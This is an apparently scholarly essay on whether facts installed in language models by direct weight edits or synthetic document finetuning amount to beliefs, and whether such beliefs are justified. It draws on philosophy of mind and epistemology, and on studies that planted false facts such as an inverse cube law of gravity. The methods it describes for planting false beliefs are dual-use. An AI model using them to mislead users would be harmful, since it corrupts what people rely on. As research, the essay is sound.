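Several accounts of belief build on this reaction. On these accounts, an edited model's answer of 450°F is a belief if it does what a belief does, whether the model got it from real recipes, a formula or 40,000 invented documents. The accounts differ on what a belief has to do, which matters most when an edit only partly works. Suppose a model says "450°F" whenever someone asks for the best temperature for baking cakes, but sets the cake programme to 350°F when asked to write code for a smart oven, one of the tasks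 that Slocum and colleagues used.

### Belief as a good prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from how people predict behaviour. They can use physics to predict a diver's path through the air, and they can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill because they know what a heart is for. For most of what people do, crediting them with beliefs and desires and expecting them to act rationally is more useful. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On his account, to have a belief is just to behave in a pattern that this method captures simply and fairly accurately.

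If we say the oven model believes in 450°F, we predict its answer correctly but its code wrongly, and if we say it believes in 350°F, we do the reverse. We can predict both by saying that the model believes in 350°F and has a reflex that produces "450°F" after a certain kind of question, so on Dennett's account it probably lacks the edited belief. But if the model also used 450°F in recipes, safety advice and energy estimates, we would need a separate reflex for each, and the belief would become the simpler explanation. Between these two cases, both interpretations may predict equally well, and Dennett accepts that there is then no fact about which is right.

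*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a similar problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking plainly sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Someone who edits a model can likewise vary the task and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model held the belief. Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. On Dennett's account, a model can hold a belief for only as long as the prompt lasts.

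It is partly an empirical question whether the intentional stance works for language models at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested it on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case turned on an unknown yes-or-no fact, and each model responded to it in 16 ways, which included stating a probability, making a decision and taking a bet. From some of the responses, the researchers inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision a, they used

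logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are constants that they fitted for each decision. Since β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely.

For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs, but Dennett would reply that there is nothing more to having beliefs than this.

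They tested no edited facts, but their formula makes the oven model's inconsistency precise. Suppose the model's direct answers imply that z is 0.9, and that α is 0 and β is 2 for the decision about the oven. The formula then gives a 99% chance that the model will use 450°F in the code. The model uses 350°F, so no single degree of belief fits both its answers and its code. Trained facts may show the same mismatch, though. Some of the weaker models needed more confidence before acting when the researchers framed the same decision as a bet. An editor should therefore check whether the model also fails to act on trained facts that it states correctly.

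### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) starts from the dispositions people associate with a belief, which he calls its dispositional stereotype. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants one, conclude that there is something in the fridge, and feel surprised if she finds none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. To hold a belief is to match its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context.

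The stereotype for the edited belief would include saying "450°F", writing it in recipes, setting ovens to it, and concluding that bakeries use a lot of energy. The oven model has the first disposition but lacks at least one of the others. But some lapses can be excused. If Joe doesn't offer anyone his beer because he is stingy, that does not suggest he has forgotten about it. The oven model's lapse would be excused if the user had asked it to copy the settings of an existing oven.

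Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can write down a rule for what counts as an excuse, but he thinks it matters how far the deviation is likely to spread. The oven code would look like an oversight if the model used 450°F in 50 other tasks, but if it used 450°F only to answer direct questions, it would have little more than a verbal habit.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as if they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. The oven model is similar, but its case is weaker, because her judgement is sincere and nobody knows whether the model's answer expresses a judgement.

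Some dispositions in a stereotype are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. If language models have no experiences, they lack these dispositions for 350°F as well as for 450°F. This might be a reason to doubt that models have any beliefs, but it does not distinguish edited facts from trained ones.

### Belief as a causal role

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes they commonly mention are reasoning from other beliefs and looking at something in good conditions. The effects they commonly mention are forming an intention, when the belief combines with a desire, and asserting what one believes. Dispositionalists define belief by its effects alone.

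For a functionalist who counts causes as part of what makes a state a belief, origin matters to some extent. But the relevant causes are the typical or possible ones, so one unusual cause need not disqualify a state. If a knock on the head left a cook in the same state as reading a recipe would have, she could still have a belief about the recipe. A functionalist can say the same about an edit, as long as evidence could also have produced the state the edit creates.

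Functionalists also have a reason to ask why the oven model wrote 350°F, whereas the cause makes little difference on a purely dispositional account. The word "cake" in the coding task may not have triggered the edit, or it may have triggered it and later layers overrode the result. The code is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has an internal state that could have guided the code, and a small change elsewhere in the model might let it do so.

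An internal state can also affect behaviour without representing anything. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when she can only use it to soak up spilled milk. If an edit makes a model produce "450" whenever cakes come up, whatever the question, the edited state is more like the map used to soak up milk. Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations are beliefs.

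*AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that whether artificial systems can have beliefs under functionalism depends on how the role of a belief is specified. The paper discusses language agents, which are systems built around a language model. If the role consists only of behavioural and cognitive dispositions, language agents can have beliefs. If it comes from an empirical theory of human cognition, they may not, because their internal workings are so different from ours. The second version raises the same doubt about trained facts as about edited ones.

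### Looking for a belief inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because they doubt that its stable beliefs can be found from behaviour alone. For example, people reveal their confidence when they bet money, but a language model cannot collect winnings. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument for the strongest models of 2026, whose responses to hypothetical bets were largely consistent with the probabilities they stated.

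A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. To apply the standards, an editor needs a way to read the representation, such as a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. A false edited fact can still meet this standard, because the standard applies to the representation as a whole. The editor checks the probe on settled facts and then uses it to read the claim about 450°F.

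Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, since someone who controls its training data could trick it into terrible beliefs. They decided against this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less about why models succeed. But they allow that reasonableness might be a better standard for models trained on specially curated or synthetic data, as in SDF. A model that has read 40,000 documents supporting 450°F might be reasonable to believe it, even though it is wrong, whereas a direct edit gives the model no such grounds.

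Coherence means that the probe's readings should be logically consistent and should not change when only the wording does. If the probe classifies "cakes bake best at 450°F" as true, it should classify the negation as false and "cakes bake best at 450°F and Paris is in France" as true. Incoherent readings can, however, result from a flaw in the probe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a kind of probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". An editor who gets incoherent readings should therefore try the same probe on trained facts before attributing the problem to the edit.

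Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about cakes. If only a probe trained on edited facts could detect the belief that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the model would be keeping edited facts in a separate format. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard because it makes a representation useful to researchers, and they mention weak evidence that trained facts do not fully meet it either. Failing it is therefore a weak reason to deny that an edited fact is a belief.

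The oven model most clearly fails the requirement of use, which is that a model should tend to rely on the representation, in the way appropriate for a belief, when it determines its output. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by altering a model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using that representation. Doing the same to the oven model with the claim about 450°F might change its answer to a direct question, but would presumably leave the code at 350°F.

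They set no standard for how beliefs should change over time, and hesitate to impose one when the weights change. A belief that appears suddenly because of an edit could therefore meet all four standards.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues, who cite both Dennett and Herrmann and Levinstein, turn this way of thinking into a set of measurements. They judge belief depth, or how closely an edited fact resembles a trained one, by three properties:

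- **Generality**: the model uses the fact in relevant tasks and reasoning, even when the connection is indirect.
- **Robustness**: the fact withstands the model's own scrutiny and direct challenges from others.
- **Internal representations**: the model represents the claim in much the same way as it represents true statements.

In their main experiments, they installed 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time, by prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For each method, they tried variations and kept the one that worked best. The facts fall into four classes, according to how plausible they would seem to the model beforehand.

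| Class | What it conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training text, which ends too early | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before knowledge cutoff | Text about a particular recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
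| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

In the tests of behaviour, another language model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether each response fits the false fact or the true one better. The researchers leave out ambiguous responses, and the score is the share of the remaining responses that fit the false fact. If 30 responses out of 100 fit 450°F, 10 fit 350°F and 60 fit neither clearly, the score is 75%. A model can therefore score high even when most of its responses are ambiguous.

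The researchers also test the unedited model for comparison, which matters especially for events after the knowledge cutoff. Asked open-ended questions about these events, the unedited model declined to answer about half the time and the finetuned model about a fifth of the time. The researchers had also chosen surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which the event did not happen, could seem more plausible even to an unedited model.

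By these measures, direct edits were mostly shallow. Prompts influenced related reasoning, but the models often dropped the belief when challenged. SDF produced deep beliefs except in many of the egregious cases. The oven model is typical of the direct edits, which often installed one aspect or consequence of a story without the rest.

### Trained facts as the yardstick

Belief depth measures how closely an edited fact resembles a trained one. If the two behaved identically in every test, a model that believes the trained fact would also believe the edited one. Someone who thinks models have no beliefs could accept this and say the model has two equally deep habits. Belief depth is therefore better for testing whether edited and trained facts are the same kind of thing than for testing whether either is a belief.

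Trained facts also vary in depth. The usual temperature for baking cakes appears in a huge number of recipes, whereas GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent but then fail to name that parent's child. An edited fact might be shallower than the fact about cakes and deeper than the one about the celebrity. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, each false fact also competes with the true fact it contradicts, so a low score may reflect a strong old fact rather than a weak new one.

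Some differences between edited and trained facts don't count against belief. A probe might distinguish the two because of the style of the synthetic documents, and the researchers warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief".

A further difficulty is that a model can be trained to produce the behaviour that counts as belief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of facts, and put each document's fact inside a tag in the prompt before it, so that the model would learn to treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. They counted a response only if it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data,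 the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. They then rewarded the model for exactly this behaviour, and they warn that this makes the results harder to trust.

A dispositionalist, who thinks that believing a fact is just behaving as if it were true, can still explain this. The tests sample only a few of the dispositions that make up a belief, and training can improve those without improving the rest, much as coaching for an exam can raise a student's mark without teaching her the subject.

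Sutradhar and Roger say that behaviour cannot show whether a model believes a fact or has only learned to follow it, so they also examined the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues likewise say that a model might learn to act as if a statement were true without really believing it. On a dispositional account, that could only mean that the model fails to act that way in some relevant respect.

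*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) explains Schwitzgebel's distinction between superficial and deep accounts of belief, which underlies this disagreement. Superficial accounts identify a belief with a pattern in what someone does, and deep accounts identify it with whatever causes the pattern. Belief depth combines the two but has no rule for cases where they conflict. For example, a model might act on the 450°F claim in every task while a probe classifies the claim as false. Similarly, if a surgeon opened Rudolfo's head and found nothing she recognised, his clients would probably still say that he knows when their taxes are due.

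### What to say about partial success

Belief depth comes in degrees, but people usually talk as if someone either believes something or doesn't. An editor could choose a score above which an edited fact counts as a belief, but very different patterns of behavior can produce the same score. A model with a score of 50% may use 450°F in every recipe and never in code, or it may choose between the two temperatures at random in every task. The random model looks uncertain, and Smolin and Wilder could describe it with a z of about 0.5. The other model is consistent within each kind of task, and no single degree of belief describes it.

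Depth is therefore different from confidence, though both come in degrees. The oven model may give 450°F a probability of 0.95 whenever someone asks, but its belief is still shallow. Confidence also doesn't settle what someone believes. Some philosophers think that a person with a ticket in a huge lottery can be 99.99% confident of losing without quite believing that she will lose, and yet believe that her son is at school while being less confident of it.

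Robert Stalnaker's example of half-belief is a better comparison. A young child says "Daddy is a doctor" before she understands what a doctor is. As she learns what one is, she can rule out more of the possibilities that the sentence excludes, and for a while it is best to say that she half believes it. The oven model can rule out 350°F as the answer to a question, but not as a setting for an oven.

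One of Slocum and colleagues' models is harder to classify. After SDF on a false inverse cube law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Perhaps it accepts the law only for solving problems, as a scientist can work with a theory she does not think is literally true. But a scientist chooses to do this, and there is no sign that the model did.

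Some human cases are just as awkward. A person with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced a family member, but may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing relative. Some philosophers call this a belief, others deny it, and others place it in between. Schwitzgebel's account lets us describe the person's dispositions without deciding whether they amount to a belief. An engineer checking whether the edit worked can likewise say that the model will calculate with the inverse cube law but will reject it when asked to look for mistakes.

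## The view that where a belief came from matters

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it uses 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes in every recipe, oven program and energy estimate. If anything that functions as a belief is a belief, the model now believes that cakes bake at 450°F. Some philosophers would still want to know how the model came to use that temperature before agreeing that it believes this.

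People who hold this view might worry that a state with the wrong history isn't a belief at all, or that it is a belief but the model has less justification for it than it had for 350°F. Someone can accept the second worry without the first. A person who gets an opinion from a horoscope, for example, still has the opinion but has no good reason to hold it.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming Swampman, a creature physically identical to him. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends and family cannot tell the difference. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on Davidson's own theory, Swampman has no beliefs, because the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's history and Swampman has none.

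Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others have defended, have the same implication. On these theories, what a mental state represents depends on functions, and functions usually depend on the past. A heart thumps as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and pass hearts on. A heart that fails to pump still has that function, and the theories explain in a similar way how a false belief can still be about something. No part of Swampman has a past of this kind, so his brain states have no functions and represent nothing.

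If evolution alone could create functions, language models would have no beliefs, trained or edited. But Dretske holds that conditioning can also create them within an animal's life, and other philosophers allow other kinds of learning. Pretraining might then count too, since it adjusts weights according to how well they predict text. A direct edit is harder to accommodate. The editor wants the new weights to produce "450°F", which may give them a function, as a designer gives a trackpad the function of moving a cursor. But most teleological theories try to explain representation in terms of things that don't already represent anything, so they can't rely on a function that depends on an editor's intentions. Pretraining has a milder version of this problem, because people chose its objective.

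Even so, nearly all of an edited model has a training history, so it is not much like Swampman. ROME leaves the layers above its edit unchanged, and the edit produces "450" only because of what those layers learned. On Millikan's theory, a representation's content depends mostly on the systems that use it, so the edited state could get its content from those layers.

On Karen Neander's theory, what a perceptual system represents depends instead on what it has the function of responding to. A healthy frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, but a frog with a damaged thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. On her theory, the damaged frog still represents something, but gets it wrong. The theory covers only perception, but if something similar holds for facts about baking, the edited model still represents how cakes bake, but incorrectly.

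*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) defends a middle position on which even Swampman's states can come to have content. For Lalor, content depends on whether a structure persists for the right kind of reason. An edit might come to meet this condition later. If an engineer installs a correct new fact and then trains the model on recent text, the training will tend to preserve the edit because it helps with prediction. The same training would tend to undo a false edit, such as one to 450°F.

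A functionalist can reply that Swampman's brain can do everything Davidson's can, and that a science of the mind should classify states by what they can cause. This reply is easier to picture with language models. In a world where cakes really need 450°F, a model could learn this from ordinary recipes. By a huge coincidence, an edit to a model in our world could produce exactly the same weights. The two models would give the same outputs for every input, and it would be odd to say that only one of them has a belief about cakes.

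Defenders of the historical view answer that biologists do classify things by their past. A kidney that has stopped working is still a kidney. They also point out that a liquid could look and taste like water without being water, so Swampman's states could resemble beliefs without being beliefs. These replies show that a historical definition of belief is respectable, but an engineer doesn't need one to predict what the two files will do. The files' histories matter when she wants to know whether to trust their answers about cakes, which is a question about justification.

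### What a belief rests on

*Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, whose brain lesion causes groundless beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but it is not a reason she has for holding them. In Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, two students with excellent marks believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her marks. Barry believes it because he hopes it is true, so his belief doesn't rest on his marks, even though they are all the evidence he needs.

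Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. They generally think that a belief must be based on a good reason to be justified. For a fact in a language model, "evidential basis" can mean the evidence that caused the belief, the support it has now, or how readily it changes with new evidence. A cook may have learned from her grandmother that cakes bake at 350°F, still believe it because it fits what else she knows about baking, and be ready to give it up if her next ten cakes come out raw. A belief can have some of these without the others. She might forget her grandmother's advice and still have the other two, or have excellent evidence but be too stubborn to change her mind.

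Theories of the basing relation differ on what makes a belief rest on a reason. Causal theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes as the most common kind, hold that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it in the right way. Some causal theorists look for what first produced the belief, while others, such as Paul Moser, look for what sustains it now. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason roughly if the believer would be inclined to revise the belief on losing that reason.

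The phrase "in the right way" is a problem for causal theories. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not his evidence for it. Ye rules out such cases by requiring that the reason cause the belief because the person believes the reason supports it.

Pretraining probably fails Ye's test. The model never has to judge that recipes are good evidence about ovens, and at the start of training it knows nothing about recipes. SDF doesn't require such a judgement either, so on this theory a trained fact may be no more based on evidence than an edited one. John Turri's theory is less demanding. It requires only that the way the evidence causes the belief show some cognitive trait of the believer, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. A tendency to learn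 from text might count, although the learning comes from a training procedure that engineers run on the model.

Doxastic theories hold that a belief rests on a reason if the believer thinks it is a good reason, whatever caused the belief. By this standard, a model's belief could rest on reasons after SDF, because the model can cite the professional bakers in the documents. But suppose Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him, and the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel agrees, yet his belief that it is raining still doesn't rest on his belief in God. A model after SDF is in a similar position, because the same documents supply both the claim about 450°F and the opinion that there is good evidence for it.

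Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer is relevant to edits that install a true fact. A card reading convinces the lawyer that his client is innocent of a murder. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and recognises that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to make him believe the conclusion. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the lawyer's belief comes entirely from his faith in the cards. Marshall Swain asks whether the argument would have produced the belief if the cards had not.

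Swain's question is hard to answer about a lawyer, but an engineer can test it on a model. Suppose a model has been directly edited to hold a true fact and can also recite good evidence for it. The engineer can subtract the edit's matrix from the weights, put the evidence in the prompt, and see what the model answers. If it gives the answer it gave before the edit, the evidence wasn't supporting the edited belief.

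### The man with a thermometer in his head

A false edit such as 450°F makes it too easy to call edited beliefs unjustified. Another of Lehrer's examples, which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes from his 1990 book, is closer to a correct edit. A surgeon implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the result. Truetemp doesn't know the device exists, never checks a thermometer, and is only slightly puzzled about why he thinks so much about the temperature. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

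Lehrer argues against process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. If an engineer checks every fact before installing it in a model, direct editing is also a reliable process, and a reliabilist could say that the model knows those facts. Someone who shares Lehrer's reaction will say that the model merely contains correct information.

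The comparison with Truetemp makes direct editing look better than it is in one respect, because his device keeps measuring the temperature, whereas ROME stores a single answer. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who read a thermometer once and implanted the thought "it is 104 degrees", which Truetemp would still have in January. This does no harm for the boiling point of water, but an edit about who runs a company will become false unless the engineer updates it. Trained facts go out of date in the same way.

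*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* suggests that Truetemp lacks intellectual virtue. An archer becomes skilled through practice and instruction, and Truetemp has had neither. He is also neither curious nor careful about his odd new thoughts, though this is the surgeon's fault. A trained model has had something like practice, since pretraining repeatedly corrects its predictions. SDF provides some practice with the new fact, and ROME provides none. But if virtue requires curiosity about where one's beliefs come from, pretraining doesn't provide that either, because each text changes the model's weights without the model first considering its source.

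Plantinga has a different diagnosis, which exapologist (2010) quotes in *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample*. Truetemp presumably believes that he is built like other people and that other people can't sense the temperature this way. Everyone he meets also scoffs at his claim that he can. This gives him a defeater, a reason to give up his belief about the temperature. Suppose an engineer correctly edits a model to name the winner of an election held a year after its training text ends. If the model has learned when its training text ends, and that models don't know about later events, it has a defeater much like Truetemp's. The defeater is stronger for the 450°F claim, because everything the model learned from real recipes counts against it. On Plantinga's diagnosis, a correct edit that fits with the model's other beliefs faces no such defeater.

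Truetemp may not be a very good test of reliabilism. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, looked at real people who had received new perceptual faculties and found that they have to go through a long and difficult adaptation, in which their neural circuitry reorganises and they learn new skills. Truetemp would have to adapt in the same way, and Beebe finds that readers who realise this no longer think Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified. If that is right, it favours edits that the rest of the model has learned to work with. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people's reactions to Truetemp depend on which other examples they considered first. Reactions that shift so easily are weak evidence about justification in people, and probably weaker evidence about it in language models.

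### Finding out about the pill

Truetemp never learns about his device. In a passage that Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Richard Joyce describes someone who does learn where a belief came from. Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Your belief is true, and the discovery doesn't suggest otherwise, but Joyce says that it should undermine your faith in the belief and put it "on the dubious list".

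Bayes' theorem gives one way to see why. Let B be the fact that someone holds a belief, and p the claim believed. Then

odds of p given B = prior odds of p × P(B | p) / P(B | not p)

Suppose training leads a model to give a certain baking temperature with probability 0.9 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is not. The model is then nine times as likely to give that temperature if it is correct, so a user who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.9 after hearing the answer. Now suppose that an editor would have installed 450°F whatever temperature cakes need, and that the edit always works. The model would then answer 450°F whether or not that was correct, so its answer gives the user no reason to change her mind. A model that could reason about its own history should likewise conclude that its belief in 450°F is no evidence that the temperature is correct.

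Someone who learns that her belief came from a pill or an edit should therefore rely on the rest of her evidence. In the Napoleon case she has plenty, because she can open any history of the period. In the 450°F case, the rest of the model's evidence is its trained knowledge of baking, which supports 350°F. So if an experimenter tells a model that it was trained on something false, the model has good reason to go back to its old answer, whether or not it actually does.

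Joyce also imagines a pill that makes someone form beliefs about Napoleon in general, whose content depends on irrelevant triggers in the environment. SDF resembles this pill more than the first two. A direct edit leaves the model's other beliefs about baking unchanged, so they can be used to check the new one. After SDF, the claims that seem to confirm 450°F, about dark crusts and what professional bakers do, may come from the same invented story. If so, they aren't independent evidence for that temperature, even though the story's content isn't random.

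Joyce used the pills to argue that learning how morality evolved should undermine moral beliefs, but Sinclair thinks such arguments are too sweeping. In one version, a belief is unjustified if we can explain it without assuming that it is true. But people are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why they believe it. The same goes for a model that learned about sunrises from text. The pill example therefore gives us reason to distrust beliefs produced by a process that would have produced them just as readily if they were false, but not every belief whose truth didn't cause it.

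### The trained model has lost its evidence too

So far the trained fact has had an advantage because real recipes produced it. But the model no longer has access to the recipes it learned 350°F from, except for any passages it happens to have memorised, just as a Swampman has no childhood to remember.

People are often in the same position. Most of us can't remember how we learned that tigers are native to Asia, and Goldman thinks we are obviously still justified in believing it. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people seldom keep track of their original reasons, that trying would clutter their minds, and that they may keep a belief until they have a positive reason to doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, the prevailing view is that remembering normally generates new content rather than only retrieving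 what was stored.

In a language model, the loss is easy to describe. In the simplest kind of training, each weight ends up at

w = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where w₀ is its starting value, η is a constant that sets the size of the steps, and each g is the adjustment that one batch of text calls for. A weight that has moved by 0.05 may have moved by 0.02 and then 0.03, or by 0.06 and then −0.01. The finished model has the total without the steps. A direct edit adds one more number to the total, and the number carries no label.

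The most serious objection to the view that origins matter is that if neither the trained model nor the edited one has its original evidence, the difference between them may lie entirely in the past. Goldman describes two people who hold the same belief from memory. One learned it from a good source and the other from a bad one, but both have irretrievably forgotten the source. Some philosophers think justification depends only on a person's present state, so both are equally justified. Others think the first person is better justified because her source was good. They would disagree in the same way about a trained and an edited model with similar weights.

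The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* also lists a problem of forgotten defeat, in which someone forgets a good reason for giving up a belief but keeps the belief. This happens constantly with models because each conversation starts from the same weights. A user may convince a model that one of its answers is wrong, but the model gives the same answer in the next conversation. The problem affects trained and edited facts equally.

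### Support, tracking and testimony

A defender of trained facts can answer that the model has kept other evidence for 350°F. It has also learned that a very hot oven browns the outside of a cake before the middle is done, and that most recipes give a temperature near 350°F. These facts still support the trained answer, even if the model retains none of the recipes it was trained on. They remain after a direct edit, and they count against 450°F.

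This seems the best reply, because it doesn't depend on the past. But it works only for facts with many connections. The name of a celebrity's mother has little support from other facts in the model, whether it was learned in training or added by an edit. A belief can also have support that it isn't based on, as with Barry's marks. Kevin McCain's version of the causal theory suggests a test, because it requires that a belief would change if someone intervened on the reasons for it. An engineer could alter the model's facts about browning and see whether its answer about oven temperature changes. If the answer stays the same, the facts about browning may support 350°F without the belief being based on them.

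Another reply is that training tracks the truth. Philosophers call a belief sensitive when the believer would not hold it if it were false. The trained belief that cakes should be baked at 350°F is probably sensitive, because recipes depend on how cakes turn out. The false edited belief isn't, because the model holds it even though it is false. But Sinclair points out that no false belief is sensitive, and some false beliefs are justified. An example might be a model's belief in a widespread myth that it learned from otherwise reliable reference books.

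Edited beliefs can also be more sensitive to the truth than trained ones. An editor who looks up each fact in a good source may track the truth better than web text does, and will certainly do so for events after the text ends. The useful contrast is between an editor who would have installed the claim whether or not it was true and a source that would have changed with the facts. Someone who thinks only the present matters to justification will call even this contrast irrelevant, though it would still help a user judge how far to trust the model's answer.

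If a careful editor can be such a source, perhaps an edit is a kind of testimony, though how closely it resembles testimony depends on the method. People get most of their knowledge from others, and the philosopher J. L. Austin wrote that "believing in other persons, in authority and testimony, is an essential part" of communicating. A listener understands what a speaker tells her and can decide not to believe it, but ROME gives the model no statement to understand and no speaker to assess. A system prompt is much closer to ordinary testimony. SDF has the form of testimony, but it presents one editor's decision as the agreement of thousands of separate writers. Anyone who treated the documents as independent would become far too confident, even if the editor was right.

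A developer could bring edits closer to testimony by telling the model about them. If the model had good evidence that its developer edits outdated facts and checks each correction, it would have a reason to trust its new answers, like Truetemp after the surgeon has explained the device and shown him a thermometer. If the developer were careless, learning about the edits would give the model a reason to doubt those answers, like the news about the pill. Knowing that a fact is an edit can raise or lower the model's justification for believing it, depending on who made the edit and why.

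### What philosophers count as knowledge

Whether origins matter also depends on what people mean by knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people to rate five definitions of it from 1 to 5. About half of the respondents were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. The table counts ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

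| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that we can't analyse further | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

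The definition of knowledge that philosophers liked best takes into account how a belief came about. Fierro and colleagues interpret it for language models as true belief with a cause that is "motivated only by truthfulness". A careful engineer's correct edit might qualify as knowledge if her motives count as part of the cause, but the model's own motives, if it has any, played no part in the edit.

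For justified true belief, the researchers propose either tracing a model's answer to training text that clearly states it or checking a chain of reasoning that leads to it. Tracing would lead to recipes for 350°F, to invented documents for an SDF edit, and to no training text for a direct edit. The second test depends only on what the model can do now. When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it gave a sound argument that they are mammals, which the researchers counted as justification. But a model might produce such an argument without holding the belief because of it, as the lawyer did.

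A stricter version of the true-belief definition requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the believer holds. Llama 3 8B also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By that standard, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, even though that fact came from training rather than an edit.

Fierro and colleagues also asked whether language models know anything at present. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of computer scientists. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of computer scientists. The respondents were volunteers, mostly recruited through mailing lists, who answered in 2024 or earlier, about models much weaker than those of 2026. The survey didn't cover editing,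 but a philosopher who thinks language models know nothing can't also think they know trained facts better than edited ones.

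## Do edited facts survive challenge?

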